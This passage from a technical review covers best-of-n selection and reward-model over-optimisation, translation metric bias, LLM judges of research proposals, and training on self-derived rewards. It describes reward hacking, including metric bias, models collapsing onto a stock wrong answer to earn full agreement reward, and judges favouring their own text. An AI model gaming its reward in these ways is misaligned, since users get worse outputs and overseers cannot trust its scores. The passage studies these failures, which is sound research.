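Increasing λ raises average quality as long as quality and proxy percentile have a positive covariance among the outputs that the method returns, meaning that higher-scoring outputs are still better on average. Once the covariance is negative, increasing λ lowers average quality, so the best λ is where the covariance is zero.

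Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose a method with only one, *Best-of-Poisson*. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. The probability that the winner's percentile is at most u is

u · e^(−μ(1 − u)),

where u accounts for the candidate that is always present and the exponential for the random number of others.

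Best-of-Poisson comes very close to the distribution that gives the highest average proxy percentile for a given KL divergence. At the same average percentile, its divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher. Sampling from the ideal distribution directly would require a sum over every possible text. However, Best-of-Poisson is efficient only at raising the proxy score, so like any other method it over-optimises if μ is too large.

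### Tests of tuned selection

Khalaf and colleagues first tested these methods with an error they had created. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt and scored them with a reward model. They made the true score equal to the proxy score for most responses, but reversed the relationship at the top, so that a higher proxy score meant a lower true score.

When the reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-n, starting at a pool size of around 50. That size is plausible because a pool of 50 contains at least one top-5% response about 92% of the time. However, the researchers knew the true scores when they chose λ.

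Their more realistic test used the same kinds of models as Coste and colleagues. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with and without 25% label noise, and repeated each run with four random seeds. Each proxy then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

Over-optimisation appeared in only some runs. In those runs, choosing the best n or μ stopped selection at the peak gold score, and soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the peak without the later decline. When the proxy disagreed with the gold model from the start, the best λ was zero, which means choosing at random, so tuning can prevent a bad scorer from doing harm but can't make it useful.

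### Heavy-tailed errors

Occasional huge errors can make a scorer useless at large n, even if the errors are independent of quality. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x for any x above 1. Among 1,000 candidates, the largest error exceeds 1,000 in about 63% of pools, while the best quality is only about 3.2. The winner is almost always the candidate with the largest error, so its expected quality is close to average. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the largest would also be about 3.2, and quality would still influence the choice.

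Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a related result about models trained to maximise a reward with a penalty on KL divergence. If the reward's errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty allows quality to rise without limit. If they are heavy-tailed, some models can get an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the base model. The errors they measured in actual reward models were consistent with light tails.

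Independent heavy-tailed errors can bring quality back down to the average of a single sample, but not below it. If selection does worse than a single sample, as it did with the weak scorer in Huang and colleagues' tests, the errors must be related to quality, with worse outputs getting more inflated scores. This and the measurements by Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors on particular kinds of output are more likely than random extreme errors to cause over-optimisation in today's reward models.

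Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use "heavy-tailed" in a different sense, to describe the proxy scores themselves after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. The tail is heavy if many outputs score close to 1 and light if few do. In their model, the chance that an output scores at least 1 − x is x^(1/κ), where a larger κ means a heavier tail.

At κ = 5, about 63% of outputs score above 0.9 and the average is 0.83, so stronger selection can raise the average by at most 0.17. At κ = 0.2, the average is 0.17, and only one output in 100,000 scores above 0.9. Their theory favours cautious selection in the heavy-tailed case, where there is little to gain, and bolder selection in the light-tailed case. Their method estimates κ for each prompt from the candidates' scores, then chooses a rule between soft best-of-n and a χ² penalty like the one in Huang and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm.

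Hsu and colleagues report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human-preference tests, across a range of base models and reward models. However, an accurate scorer and an inaccurate one can give the same distribution of scores. The shape of the distribution indicates how much the score could rise, but a user still needs other evidence that a higher score means a better output.

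### Preferring typical outputs

If proxies fail mostly on unusual outputs, favouring typical ones should help. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, select the candidate with the highest value of

proxy score + β · average similarity to all the candidates.

An embedding model measures the similarity between candidates. At β = 0 the method is ordinary best-of-n, and at very large β it is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which returns the candidate most similar on average to the others, regardless of its proxy score.

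They chose similarity over probability because small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a text. Under KL divergence, "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" are unrelated outputs, but their embeddings are close. When they used a KL penalty instead, it did not improve on best-of-n in most cases.

The tests used three proxies whose rankings correlated only weakly with the gold model's, at 0.32 to 0.40. With up to 128 candidates, the combined score beat both ordinary best-of-n and minimum Bayes risk decoding in most settings. The best β ranged from 0.05 to 20 depending on the proxy and the data, so a user can't rely on a published value. Gold scores for the candidate outputs from about ten prompts were enough to find a good β.

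Over-optimisation can begin with few candidates. Jinnai and colleagues cite an experiment with 25% label noise in which best-of-n got worse beyond 16 candidates. In their own test, with a proxy trained on little data, quality fell beyond 32.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead measure typicality with a small network trained to predict the features that a reward model computes in one of its inner layers. They train the network on ordinary responses from the base model. It predicts poorly on responses unlike these, so a large prediction error marks a response as unusual. Their method, *caution*, subtracts a multiple of this error from the proxy score.

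They tested it on questions with known answers, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the small reward model OASST. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the best n and at n = 512. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Score | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best n | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 |
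|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Prediction error only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On BIG-Bench Hard, selecting by the reward model's score lost nine-tenths of its peak accuracy. Choosing the most typical response prevented almost all of this fall. Adding the reward model's score to this criterion made the results worse, so the reward model was harmful at large n on these tasks. The MATH-500 accuracies are unusually low for this base model, so the differences between selection methods are more informative than the absolute accuracies.

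### Voting among the winners of small pools

Best-of-n depends partly on luck, because a different pool from the same model may have a different winner. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, examined 500 mathematics problems with 64 candidates each. On about 175 of them, best-of-n chose the right answer in between 10% and 90% of repeated pools. If the right answer wins more often than any other answer, a vote among the winners of many pools would almost always find it.

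Drawing many pools would be expensive, so their method reuses one:

1. Generate and score N candidates.
2. Draw m of them at random, with replacement, and note the final answer of the one with the highest score.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times, which needs no further use of the language model.
4. Return the answer that won most often.

Suppose five candidates, ranked from highest score to lowest, give the answers A, B, B, C and B. Best-of-n returns A. With m = 2, the five candidates win 36%, 28%, 20%, 12% and 4% of the draws, so B wins with 52%.

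The subsets must be much smaller than the pool. If m equals N, the top-scoring candidate appears in about 63% of the subsets and wins every time it appears, so the method returns the same answer as best-of-n. Rakhsha and colleagues let m grow more slowly than N and give a procedure for choosing it. Their method beat best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, base model and reward model. The method requires final answers that software can match, so it doesn't suit essays.

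The method is close to the Borda vote that Kang and colleagues used with self-certainty. The candidate at rank r wins a share [(N − r + 1)ᵐ − (N − r)ᵐ] / Nᵐ of the draws. For large N, this share is nearly proportional to (N − r + 1)ᵐ⁻¹, which is the candidate's weight in a Borda vote with p = m − 1. Their best p with 64 candidates was 1.2, so a score as weak as self-certainty would need subsets of about two candidates.

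### What the remedies need

Nearly all the scorers in these experiments were trained on labels from humans or a gold model. The table shows what else each remedy needs.

| Remedy | Further labels or true scores |
|---|---|
| Lowest score in an ensemble | None |
| Variance penalty (Coste and colleagues) | Some to set the penalty, though many values worked |
| HedgeTune (Khalaf and colleagues) | True scores for a sample of outputs |
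| Similarity bonus (Jinnai and colleagues) | True scores for the candidates to about ten prompts |
| Caution (Yu and colleagues) | None to train the predictor, some to choose the size of the penalty |
| Majority of the Bests (Rakhsha and colleagues) | None |
| Best-of-Tails (Hsu and colleagues) | None to estimate the tail |

Methods that use no further labels rely on an assumption about where the score goes wrong. An ensemble works if the scorers disagree about bad outputs, and caution works if bad outputs are unusual. Voting among winners works if the right answer wins more often than any wrong one. A common misconception can violate all three assumptions at once.

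### Errors in the gold model

The gold model imitates human preference imperfectly. Gao and colleagues point out that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. If labellers prefer answers that merely look correct, the gold model may learn the same preference, and a persuasive wrong answer then scores as an improvement in the simulation.

The gold model and the proxy may also make the same mistakes, because both are language models with similar training. Selecting an output that both overrate raises both scores, so the simulation understates over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of this in their reinforcement-learning results. They measured less over-optimisation when the grader was a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies than when it was PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data.

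### Curves for label-free scores

Some of these experiments include scores that are label-free or nearly so. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which favours typical outputs, needs only an embedding model. Jinnai and colleagues used a gold model to grade its selections from up to 128 candidates. It did worse in most settings than their score combining typicality with a reward model, so even a weak reward model usually helped.

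Caution without the proxy score uses human labels only indirectly, because the features it predicts come from a reward model trained on human preferences. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell by only one percentage point as the number of candidates rose from the best n to 512.

Yu and colleagues also tried a version that predicts the output of a random network, which removes this dependence on labels. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.0% at the best n to 72.9% at 512 candidates. The best n may have been very small, so these two figures alone do not show that the score ever helped. The drop shows that a score made without human labels can also select worse answers as the pool grows, as averaged self-certainty did on competition mathematics. The contrast with the reward model's features suggests that information from human labels was part of what protected accuracy.

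## Human judgements of selected outputs and reported use in products

A reward model that stands in for human preference may share the scorer's mistakes, so some researchers ask people to judge the selected outputs. Machine translation has the longest record of such studies. It also has many automatic metrics for rating translations, any of which can serve as a scorer.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

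Most translation metrics compare a translation with a *reference*, usually a professional's translation of the same text. A system translating new text has no reference, but it can use such a metric to compare its candidate translations with one another. Minimum Bayes risk decoding does this and returns the candidate that is most similar, on average, to the others.

Suppose a model translates a notice in three ways, and a metric gives these similarities:

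| Candidate | With A | With B | With C | Average with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The shop opens at nine. | – | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| B: The store opens at nine. | 0.9 | – | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| C: The shop closes at nine. | 0.7 | 0.6 | – | 0.65 |

The method returns A. B counts in A's favour even though its wording differs, which wouldn't happen in a majority vote. But the calculation never uses the original notice, so if two of the three candidates had said "closes", the method would probably have returned one of those, whatever the notice said.

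Engineers used this rule in speech recognition and statistical translation long before *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) combined it with neural metrics. Human raters in that study preferred the selected translations to those from greedy decoding, and two studies from 2023 had the same result.

The method is label-free only if its metric doesn't rely on human ratings. MetricX, BLEURT and the COMET family are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. BLEU, chrF and TER only compare words or characters, and YiSi compares embeddings from a pretrained model, so these four need no ratings. *Quality estimation* metrics, which score a translation directly against the source text, are also trained on human ratings, and selecting with one of them is ordinary best-of-n with a reward model.

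### Metric bias

When a system selects translations by their score on a metric, that score rises more than their quality does. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, call this *metric bias* and treat it as a form of reward hacking. They sampled 128 translations of each sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them with 17 metrics. The table gives average scores over 14 language pairs. Lower is better for MetricX, which counts errors, and higher is better for the other two.

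| Selected by | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection (greedy decoding) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 50.4 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 58.6 |

Translations scored best on whichever metric was used to select them. Scores on related metrics also moved together, which is more troublesome. Selecting by MetricX raised the XCOMET-XXL score by 3.2 points, while the chrF score fell by 6.9. The table alone doesn't show whether the XCOMET-XXL gain reflects better translations or errors common to both metrics. Selecting with one metric and evaluating with another may therefore not prevent inflated results, although some researchers had assumed it would.

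### What the human raters found

Kovacs and colleagues therefore had people rate translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs: English to Hausa, Swahili, Hindi, Malayalam and German, and Chinese to English. Raters marked every error, and each translation got a penalty between 0 and 25. One rater scored all the translations of a given passage, so differences in strictness between raters could not favour one method.

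In human judgements, selection by a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. It was significantly worse in four cases, including MetricX on Chinese to English. Other neural metrics had scored those selections significantly higher than the greedy translations, so the neural metrics did share mistakes.

Selection often made translations more fluent but less accurate. These are the average penalties for user reviews translated from Chinese to English, where the "metric ensemble" combines several metrics:

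| Type of error | Greedy decoding | MetricX | Metric ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy | 1.23 | 2.36 | 1.35 |
| Other | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Total | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.06 |

Selecting by MetricX more than halved the fluency errors but nearly doubled the accuracy errors. Accuracy got worse for most language pairs, but not for every kind of text. On user reviews translated from English to German, the accuracy penalty fell from 2.32 to 0.89.

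Kovacs and colleagues suggest that this explains the conflict with the earlier studies. Older translation systems wrote less fluently, so selecting with a metric that favoured fluent text could improve their output. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, and raters scored them better than the professional references in all six language pairs. Selection therefore had less room to improve them, and the harm from the bias could outweigh the gain.

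The human ratings also compare selection only with greedy decoding, not with a random candidate from the same 128. Greedy decoding is often the stronger baseline, so outputs selected by a metric could have been better than random candidates and still have been rated below greedy outputs. Because the pool size was always 128, the ratings can't show whether a smaller pool would have been better.

### Combining metrics

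An ensemble of metrics did improve the translations. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each metric, then returned the one with the best average rank. The version with all the metrics that permit commercial use beat greedy decoding significantly, and was the best method for every language pair except English to Hindi. It included both word-matching and neural metrics, and a version without the word-matching metrics did slightly worse overall.

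One sentence shows why combining metrics helps. A customer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the Chinese text says that the seller has not sent it yet but can send it in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy. Two other metrics, COMET22 and CometKiwi23-XXL, scored it low, so the ensembles that included them selected a different translation.

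The same example shows how noisy human ratings can be. One selected translation said "it was not ready yet" and got no accuracy penalty, while another said "it is not yet ready" and got a 5-point penalty. Each translation had only one rater, which Kovacs and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Averaging over 400 passages reduces much of this noise, but small differences between methods remain doubtful.

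The metrics agreed only weakly with the raters on these translations. The neural metrics had rank correlations of 0.05 to 0.13 for English to German and 0.25 to 0.34 for Chinese to English. Without ties, a rank correlation of 0.1 means that a metric puts 55% of pairs in the same order as the rater. All of these translations came from greedy decoding or a selection method, and metrics may do better on an ordinary pool, which contains more obviously bad candidates.

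These results are only indirect evidence about label-free scores, because raters did not assess translations selected by chrF or another word-matching metric alone. Each metric used alone was trained on human ratings, and this training did not prevent the bias.

### Expert judgement of research proposals

Many open-ended tasks lack the fairly clear standards of accuracy that translation has. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A model that could do this would be useful for scoring research ideas, which have no reference answers to check against.

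They built the benchmark in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions.
2. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each one.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. The team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs.

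Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other on 53% of comparisons, close to chance. After discussion, they agreed with the most confident judgements 68% of the time. On the final 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the lowest-scoring model agreed about 41% of the time. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general agent benchmarks.

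We can convert these percentages into expected gains from best-of-n with the joint normal model used earlier. A score with correlation ρ to quality orders a random pair correctly with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. The AI model's 60% accuracy therefore corresponds to ρ = 0.31, and the researcher's 77% to ρ = 0.75. The highest-scoring of 64 candidates would then be an expected 0.72 standard deviations better than average with the AI model as scorer, and 1.76 with the researcher. Both figures are too high for ordinary pools, because the benchmark kept only pairs with a clear difference.

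The result for pairs of proposals on the same research question matters most for best-of-n. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs on different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs on the same question.

Baig and colleagues identify a likely cause. In 42% of cases where both proposals addressed the same question, the models' explanations focused on how well each proposal answered it, compared with 5% of cases where the proposals addressed different questions. The models had the same instructions as the researchers, who were told not to focus on this. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Most users want an answer to the question they asked, so this bias may do less harm in other applications.

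The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour for discussion, or about ten minutes per proposal in total. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The labels may therefore reflect first impressions, and a model that disagrees with them could be right.

Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest. When it scored one proposal at a time, as a best-of-n scorer usually would, its accuracy rose from 46% to 58%. It was the only model that improved in both formats.

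A second study found that model judges are too lenient. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models whether 327 research proposals were methodologically sound and compared their verdicts with those of experts. The models passed 91.2% of the proposals that experts rated highly and 64.8% of those that experts rated low. If half of a pool were sound, a random pick from the proposals that passed would be sound 58% of the time. Prompts that told the models to be more critical raised the share of weak proposals they rejected from 35% to 85%. But a combined measure of accuracy on both groups rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%, so the stricter judges probably rejected many sound proposals too.

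### Order, length and a model's own writing

A judge's biases matter for selection only if they affect candidates for the same prompt differently, as bias from presentation order does. When Baig and colleagues swapped the two proposals in a pair, a model's estimate of each proposal's probability of winning changed by up to 25 percentage points. A developer can average over both orders, which doubles the number of judgements, or score candidates separately. Averaging does not fully correct a judge's errors, because the models most sensitive to order also tended to be less accurate after averaging.

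Candidates can differ greatly in length. Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured the effect of length on a benchmark where GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model. The baseline model wins 50% of the time against itself by definition, but its win rate rose to 64.3% when they told it to be verbose and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise. Some of this difference may reflect quality, since a very short answer can omit something useful, but the model's knowledge and ability were the same throughout.

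Best-of-n increases the effect of such a bias. Under the same normal model, if a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with length, the winner is on average 0.31 standard deviations longer than a random candidate when n is 4, 0.70 when n is 64, and 0.97 when n is 1,000. Whether the extra length lowers quality depends on what else the judge detects. Similarly, in translation, people found that choosing the best of 128 candidates by one metric could increase fluency but reduce accuracy.

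A model used as a judge may also favour its own text. The research group Epoch AI had people grade models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and graphic design. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met about two-thirds of the grading criteria in the first round. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models in a later round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work.

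That preference is a serious problem for a system that must choose between a model's draft and a person's. Its effect on best-of-n is less clear, because the candidates usually all come from one base model. If a judge gives them all the same unearned bonus, their ranking doesn't change, but it could change if some candidates are more typical of the model's style than others. Even a uniform bonus inflates the measured benefit when the same judge compares the selected output with human work.

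In Epoch's human grading, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models were roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Similarly, a selector may do well on questions with known answers but less well on work that people have to judge.

### Selection for individual users

Even reliable average ratings would not show what a particular person wants. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) studied selection for individual users on five writing tasks, including news headlines and product reviews. For each task they took the 20 or 30 people with the longest writing histories. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 30 candidates per request, with examples of the user's earlier writing in its prompt.

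Zhang and He measured quality by ROUGE, the word overlap between a candidate and what the user had written, and did not ask these users which candidate they liked. A user might well prefer a headline that shares few words with their own. The scorers learned to predict ROUGE scores computed from the users' texts, so they were not label-free either.

Selecting by ROUGE itself gave steady gains as the pool grew, so the pools did contain candidates closer to the user's own text. Ordinary reward models found few of them, and Zhang and He identify two reasons:

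- *Collapse*: a reward model trained for one user may give almost the same score to everything. This happened for a quarter of users on product reviews, when the model learned from each user separately. It was more common when a user's training examples all had similar ROUGE scores.
- *Reversed ranking*: for some requests, higher-scoring candidates were worse. On titles of scholarly papers, this was true of 46% of requests with a reward model trained on all users together. Gains on the other requests roughly cancelled these losses, so selection was no better than chance.

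They combine the two in a formula for the average quality of the selected candidate:

μ + (1 − α) · [(1 − β)ρ₊ − β|ρ₋|] · σ · c√(ln N).

Here N is the number of candidates, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of quality, and c is a constant. α is the share of users with a collapsed scorer, and β is the share of requests with a reversed ranking. ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the average correlations between score and quality on normal and reversed requests. If ρ₊ is 0.5 and ρ₋ is −0.3, the factor in front of σ is 0.26 when α is 15% and β is 25%. It rises to 0.45 when no scorer collapses and β falls to 6%, so the gain is about three-quarters larger for the same number of candidates.

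Those values of α and β are the averages that Zhang and He measured before and after changing how they trained the scorers. Their version predicts both a candidate's quality and how uncertain that prediction is. The training loss is

½ log s² + (y − m)² / (2s²),

where y is the true ROUGE score, m the predicted score and s² the predicted variance. On examples that it can't predict well, the scorer can increase s², which reduces their influence on m. Selection then uses m alone. With 30 candidates, this scorer achieved between 51% and 84% of the improvement that selection by ROUGE would have given.

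The method needs a lot of writing from each user. On news headlines, Zhang and He retrained the scorer on half of each user's history, and the selected headline's average ROUGE score was 0.138 with five candidates, 0.145 with 15 and 0.141 with 30. When they used only a tenth of the history, the average fell from 0.134 with five candidates to 0.130 with 30, barely above the 0.128 for a random choice. The formula can't describe a rise followed by a fall, because √(ln N) always increases with N.

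The closest thing to a label-free scorer in this study is a general language model that reads a description of the user and then compares candidates. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in this role picked the candidate with the higher ROUGE score 49.9% of the time. Zhang and He also had a stronger, GPT-class model rate headlines from 1 to 10, and its ratings correlated with ROUGE at only 0.10. The paper compares this judge's selections with two random baselines, one slightly higher and one slightly lower, so it's unclear whether the selections were better than chance.

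The stronger judge could recognise the users' style to some extent. It ranked the user's real headline in the top five of 30 about 35% of the time, roughly twice the rate expected by chance. Recognising a person's own writing may be easier than deciding which of several imitations is closest to it.

### What laboratories have disclosed

AI companies have reported using best-of-n with internal scorers, mostly to obtain higher benchmark results. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of problems on AIME, a mathematics competition, with one sample per problem, 83% with a majority vote over 64 samples, and 93% when a "learned scoring function" re-ranked 1,000 samples. The 93% result used both a different selector and more samples than the 83% result, so the scorer's own contribution is uncertain.

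OpenAI also reported results for a version of o1 that competed under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allow 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many programs and chose 50 using the public test cases, tests that the model had written, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 when the 50 programs were chosen at random. This comparison isolates the effect of selection, but not the separate effects of the three signals.

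*Introducing Claude 4* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar procedure for fixing real software issues. The model made several attempts at each issue, and software discarded those that broke the project's existing tests. An "internal scoring model" then picked one of the rest. Accuracy on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 72.5% to 79.4% for Claude Opus 4 and from 72.7% to 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic did not state how many attempts the model made or how much of the gain came from discarding attempts that broke tests.

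Customers may not get the system that produced a result of this kind. When Anthropic reported gains from parallel sampling with Claude 3.7 Sonnet earlier in 2025, it said that the released model did not offer the feature. Neither company explained in these announcements how it trained its scorer. If the training used problems with known answers or human ratings, the gains are evidence for supervised selection, not for label-free scores. The announcements also gave no human ratings of selected essays, advice or other open-ended writing.

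## What happens when the same scores are used for training

Best-of-n selection leaves the base model unchanged, but training on the same score changes the model, so it can learn to write whatever scores highly, including text it would almost never have produced before. In experiments, training on label-free scores usually raises accuracy at first, sometimes as much as training on known answers does. With enough further training, accuracy usually falls while the score stays high or keeps rising.

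### Two ways to train on a score

The simpler way is to fine-tune on selected outputs. The developer draws n candidates for each of many prompts, keeps the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt, and trains the model to imitate these outputs. If the imitation were perfect, one round would build the sharpening into the weights, making a single sample equivalent to best-of-n. Further rounds would compound the effect. After one round with n = 8, an output would score at or below the original model's percentile u with probability u⁸, so the best of eight such outputs would do so with probability u⁶⁴. Four rounds would draw 32 candidates per prompt in total and make a single sample equivalent to best-of-4,096 from the original model.

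The other way is reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt several times, each answer gets a reward, and an update makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. With a majority vote as the label-free score, an answer earns 1 if it agrees with the most common answer and 0 otherwise. When five of eight answers agree, the average reward is 0.625, so the update raises the probability of those five with weight 0.375 and lowers that of the other three with weight 0.625. The updated model then answers the next prompts, and the process repeats for hundreds of steps.

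Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely, but reinforcement learning has no such cap. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses training on the majority reward with a KL-divergence penalty of strength β. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a reward for a correct final answer.) The ideal update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β). A real update moves only part of the way, but the next one starts where it ended, so the answer's share approaches 100%. On four problems, the most common answer's share of the samples rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

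If the penalty measures distance from the original model, the total multiplication at the optimum is e^(1/β), where β is the penalty's strength. He and colleagues tested a strength of 0.005, which gives e²⁰⁰, too large to be a meaningful limit. The penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

Developers can also use selected outputs to train a scorer. An early example is *West-of-N* (2024), in which Pace, Mallinson and colleagues scored n candidates with a reward model, paired the best with the worst, and trained a reward model on these pairs as if people had compared them. This helped about as much as adding a similar amount of human preference data.

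Extreme pairs are useful because their labels are more reliable. In the independent normal model used earlier, with errors that vary as much as quality, the score orders a random pair correctly 75% of the time, and the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 answers more than 99% of the time. But if the first reward model overrates long answers, many pairs will rank a long answer above a short one, and a model trained on them will learn the same preference. The method also starts from human labels, unlike the later reward models trained with ICM or uPRM.

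### How a wrong answer earns the full reward

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 70%. The table shows the average agreement reward for this model and for three models it could become through training.

| Answers to this problem | Agreement reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30% right, 70% the same wrong answer | 0.7 | 30% |
| Always right | 1 | 100% |
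| Always the same wrong answer | 1 | 0% |
| "0", as for every other problem | 1 | 0% |

The last three models all earn the full reward. Training the first model on this problem moves it towards the third, because the wrong answer already earns the reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states as a proposition that the probability of the most likely answer converges to 1 whether or not it is right. Training on many problems can also lead to the fourth model, if giving the same answer to every problem is easier to learn than solving them.

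Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, observed this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they trained on the majority answer among 32 samples per problem. With two of their training sets, peak accuracy on new competition problems roughly matched that from training on known answers. With the third, DAPO, which contains 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the level that training on known answers eventually reached, then fell sharply.

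The agreement reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped as accuracy fell. The collapsed model wrote almost random text, followed by a stock final answer that barely depended on the problem. Stopping training at peak accuracy avoids this, but Shafayat and colleagues suggest finding that point with a small set of labelled problems.

A model trained on majority votes can reason correctly and still give a wrong final answer. In an example from *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the model had to write a nested fraction as m/n and add m and n. It correctly worked out 109/33 and the sum 142, then gave 0 as its final answer. The reward depends only on the final answer, so 0 gets the full reward if the other samples also end in 0.

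### Five self-derived rewards

He et al. compared five rewards by training the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with eight answers per problem. They tuned the settings separately for each reward.

| Reward | What raises it | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement with the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Slow decline |
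| Token-level entropy | Next-token distributions with little spread | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetitive text |
| Probability | High product of the chosen tokens' probabilities | Very short answers |

Training with the majority reward at first matched or exceeded the accuracy of training on known answers on three sets of competition problems. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. The model also became confident faster than when trained on known answers, as measured by the entropy of its next-token distributions.

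Sampling more answers per problem makes a majority vote more reliable for selection, but it made training less stable. Runs with 32 answers per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. He et al. then combined the most stable settings they had found, but the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes.

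They conclude that all such rewards eventually fail, whatever the settings. The evidence for this is weaker in the case of self-certainty. It stayed stable however many answers they sampled, and it did not collapse when they added a KL penalty, although it improved accuracy less. These runs covered only one pass through the data.

### What predicted collapse

Models trained on 512 or more problems collapsed within 600 steps, but those trained on 32 or 128 did not. He et al. suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much in general. After training on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems.

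This makes the method more suitable for *test-time training*, in which a developer trains a model on the unlabelled problems the model has to answer. Training on 40 competition problems raised accuracy on those problems and on a separate competition, and accuracy did not later collapse.

Models also differed in how long they trained before collapsing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, but a related Qwen model of the same size, fine-tuned on reasoning by DeepSeek, stayed stable throughout. Larger models did not always last longer, as Qwen3-1.7B outlasted Qwen3-4B. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training on known answers.

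He and colleagues therefore propose using the time to collapse as a low-compute test of whether a model is worth training. They say the test needs no known answers, but they define collapse as the step at which under 1% of the rewards match those the true answers would give, and computing that figure requires known answers. A sudden jump in agreement, like the one Shafayat and colleagues saw, might be a usable warning sign that doesn't require known answers.

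### When wrong pseudo-labels do little harm

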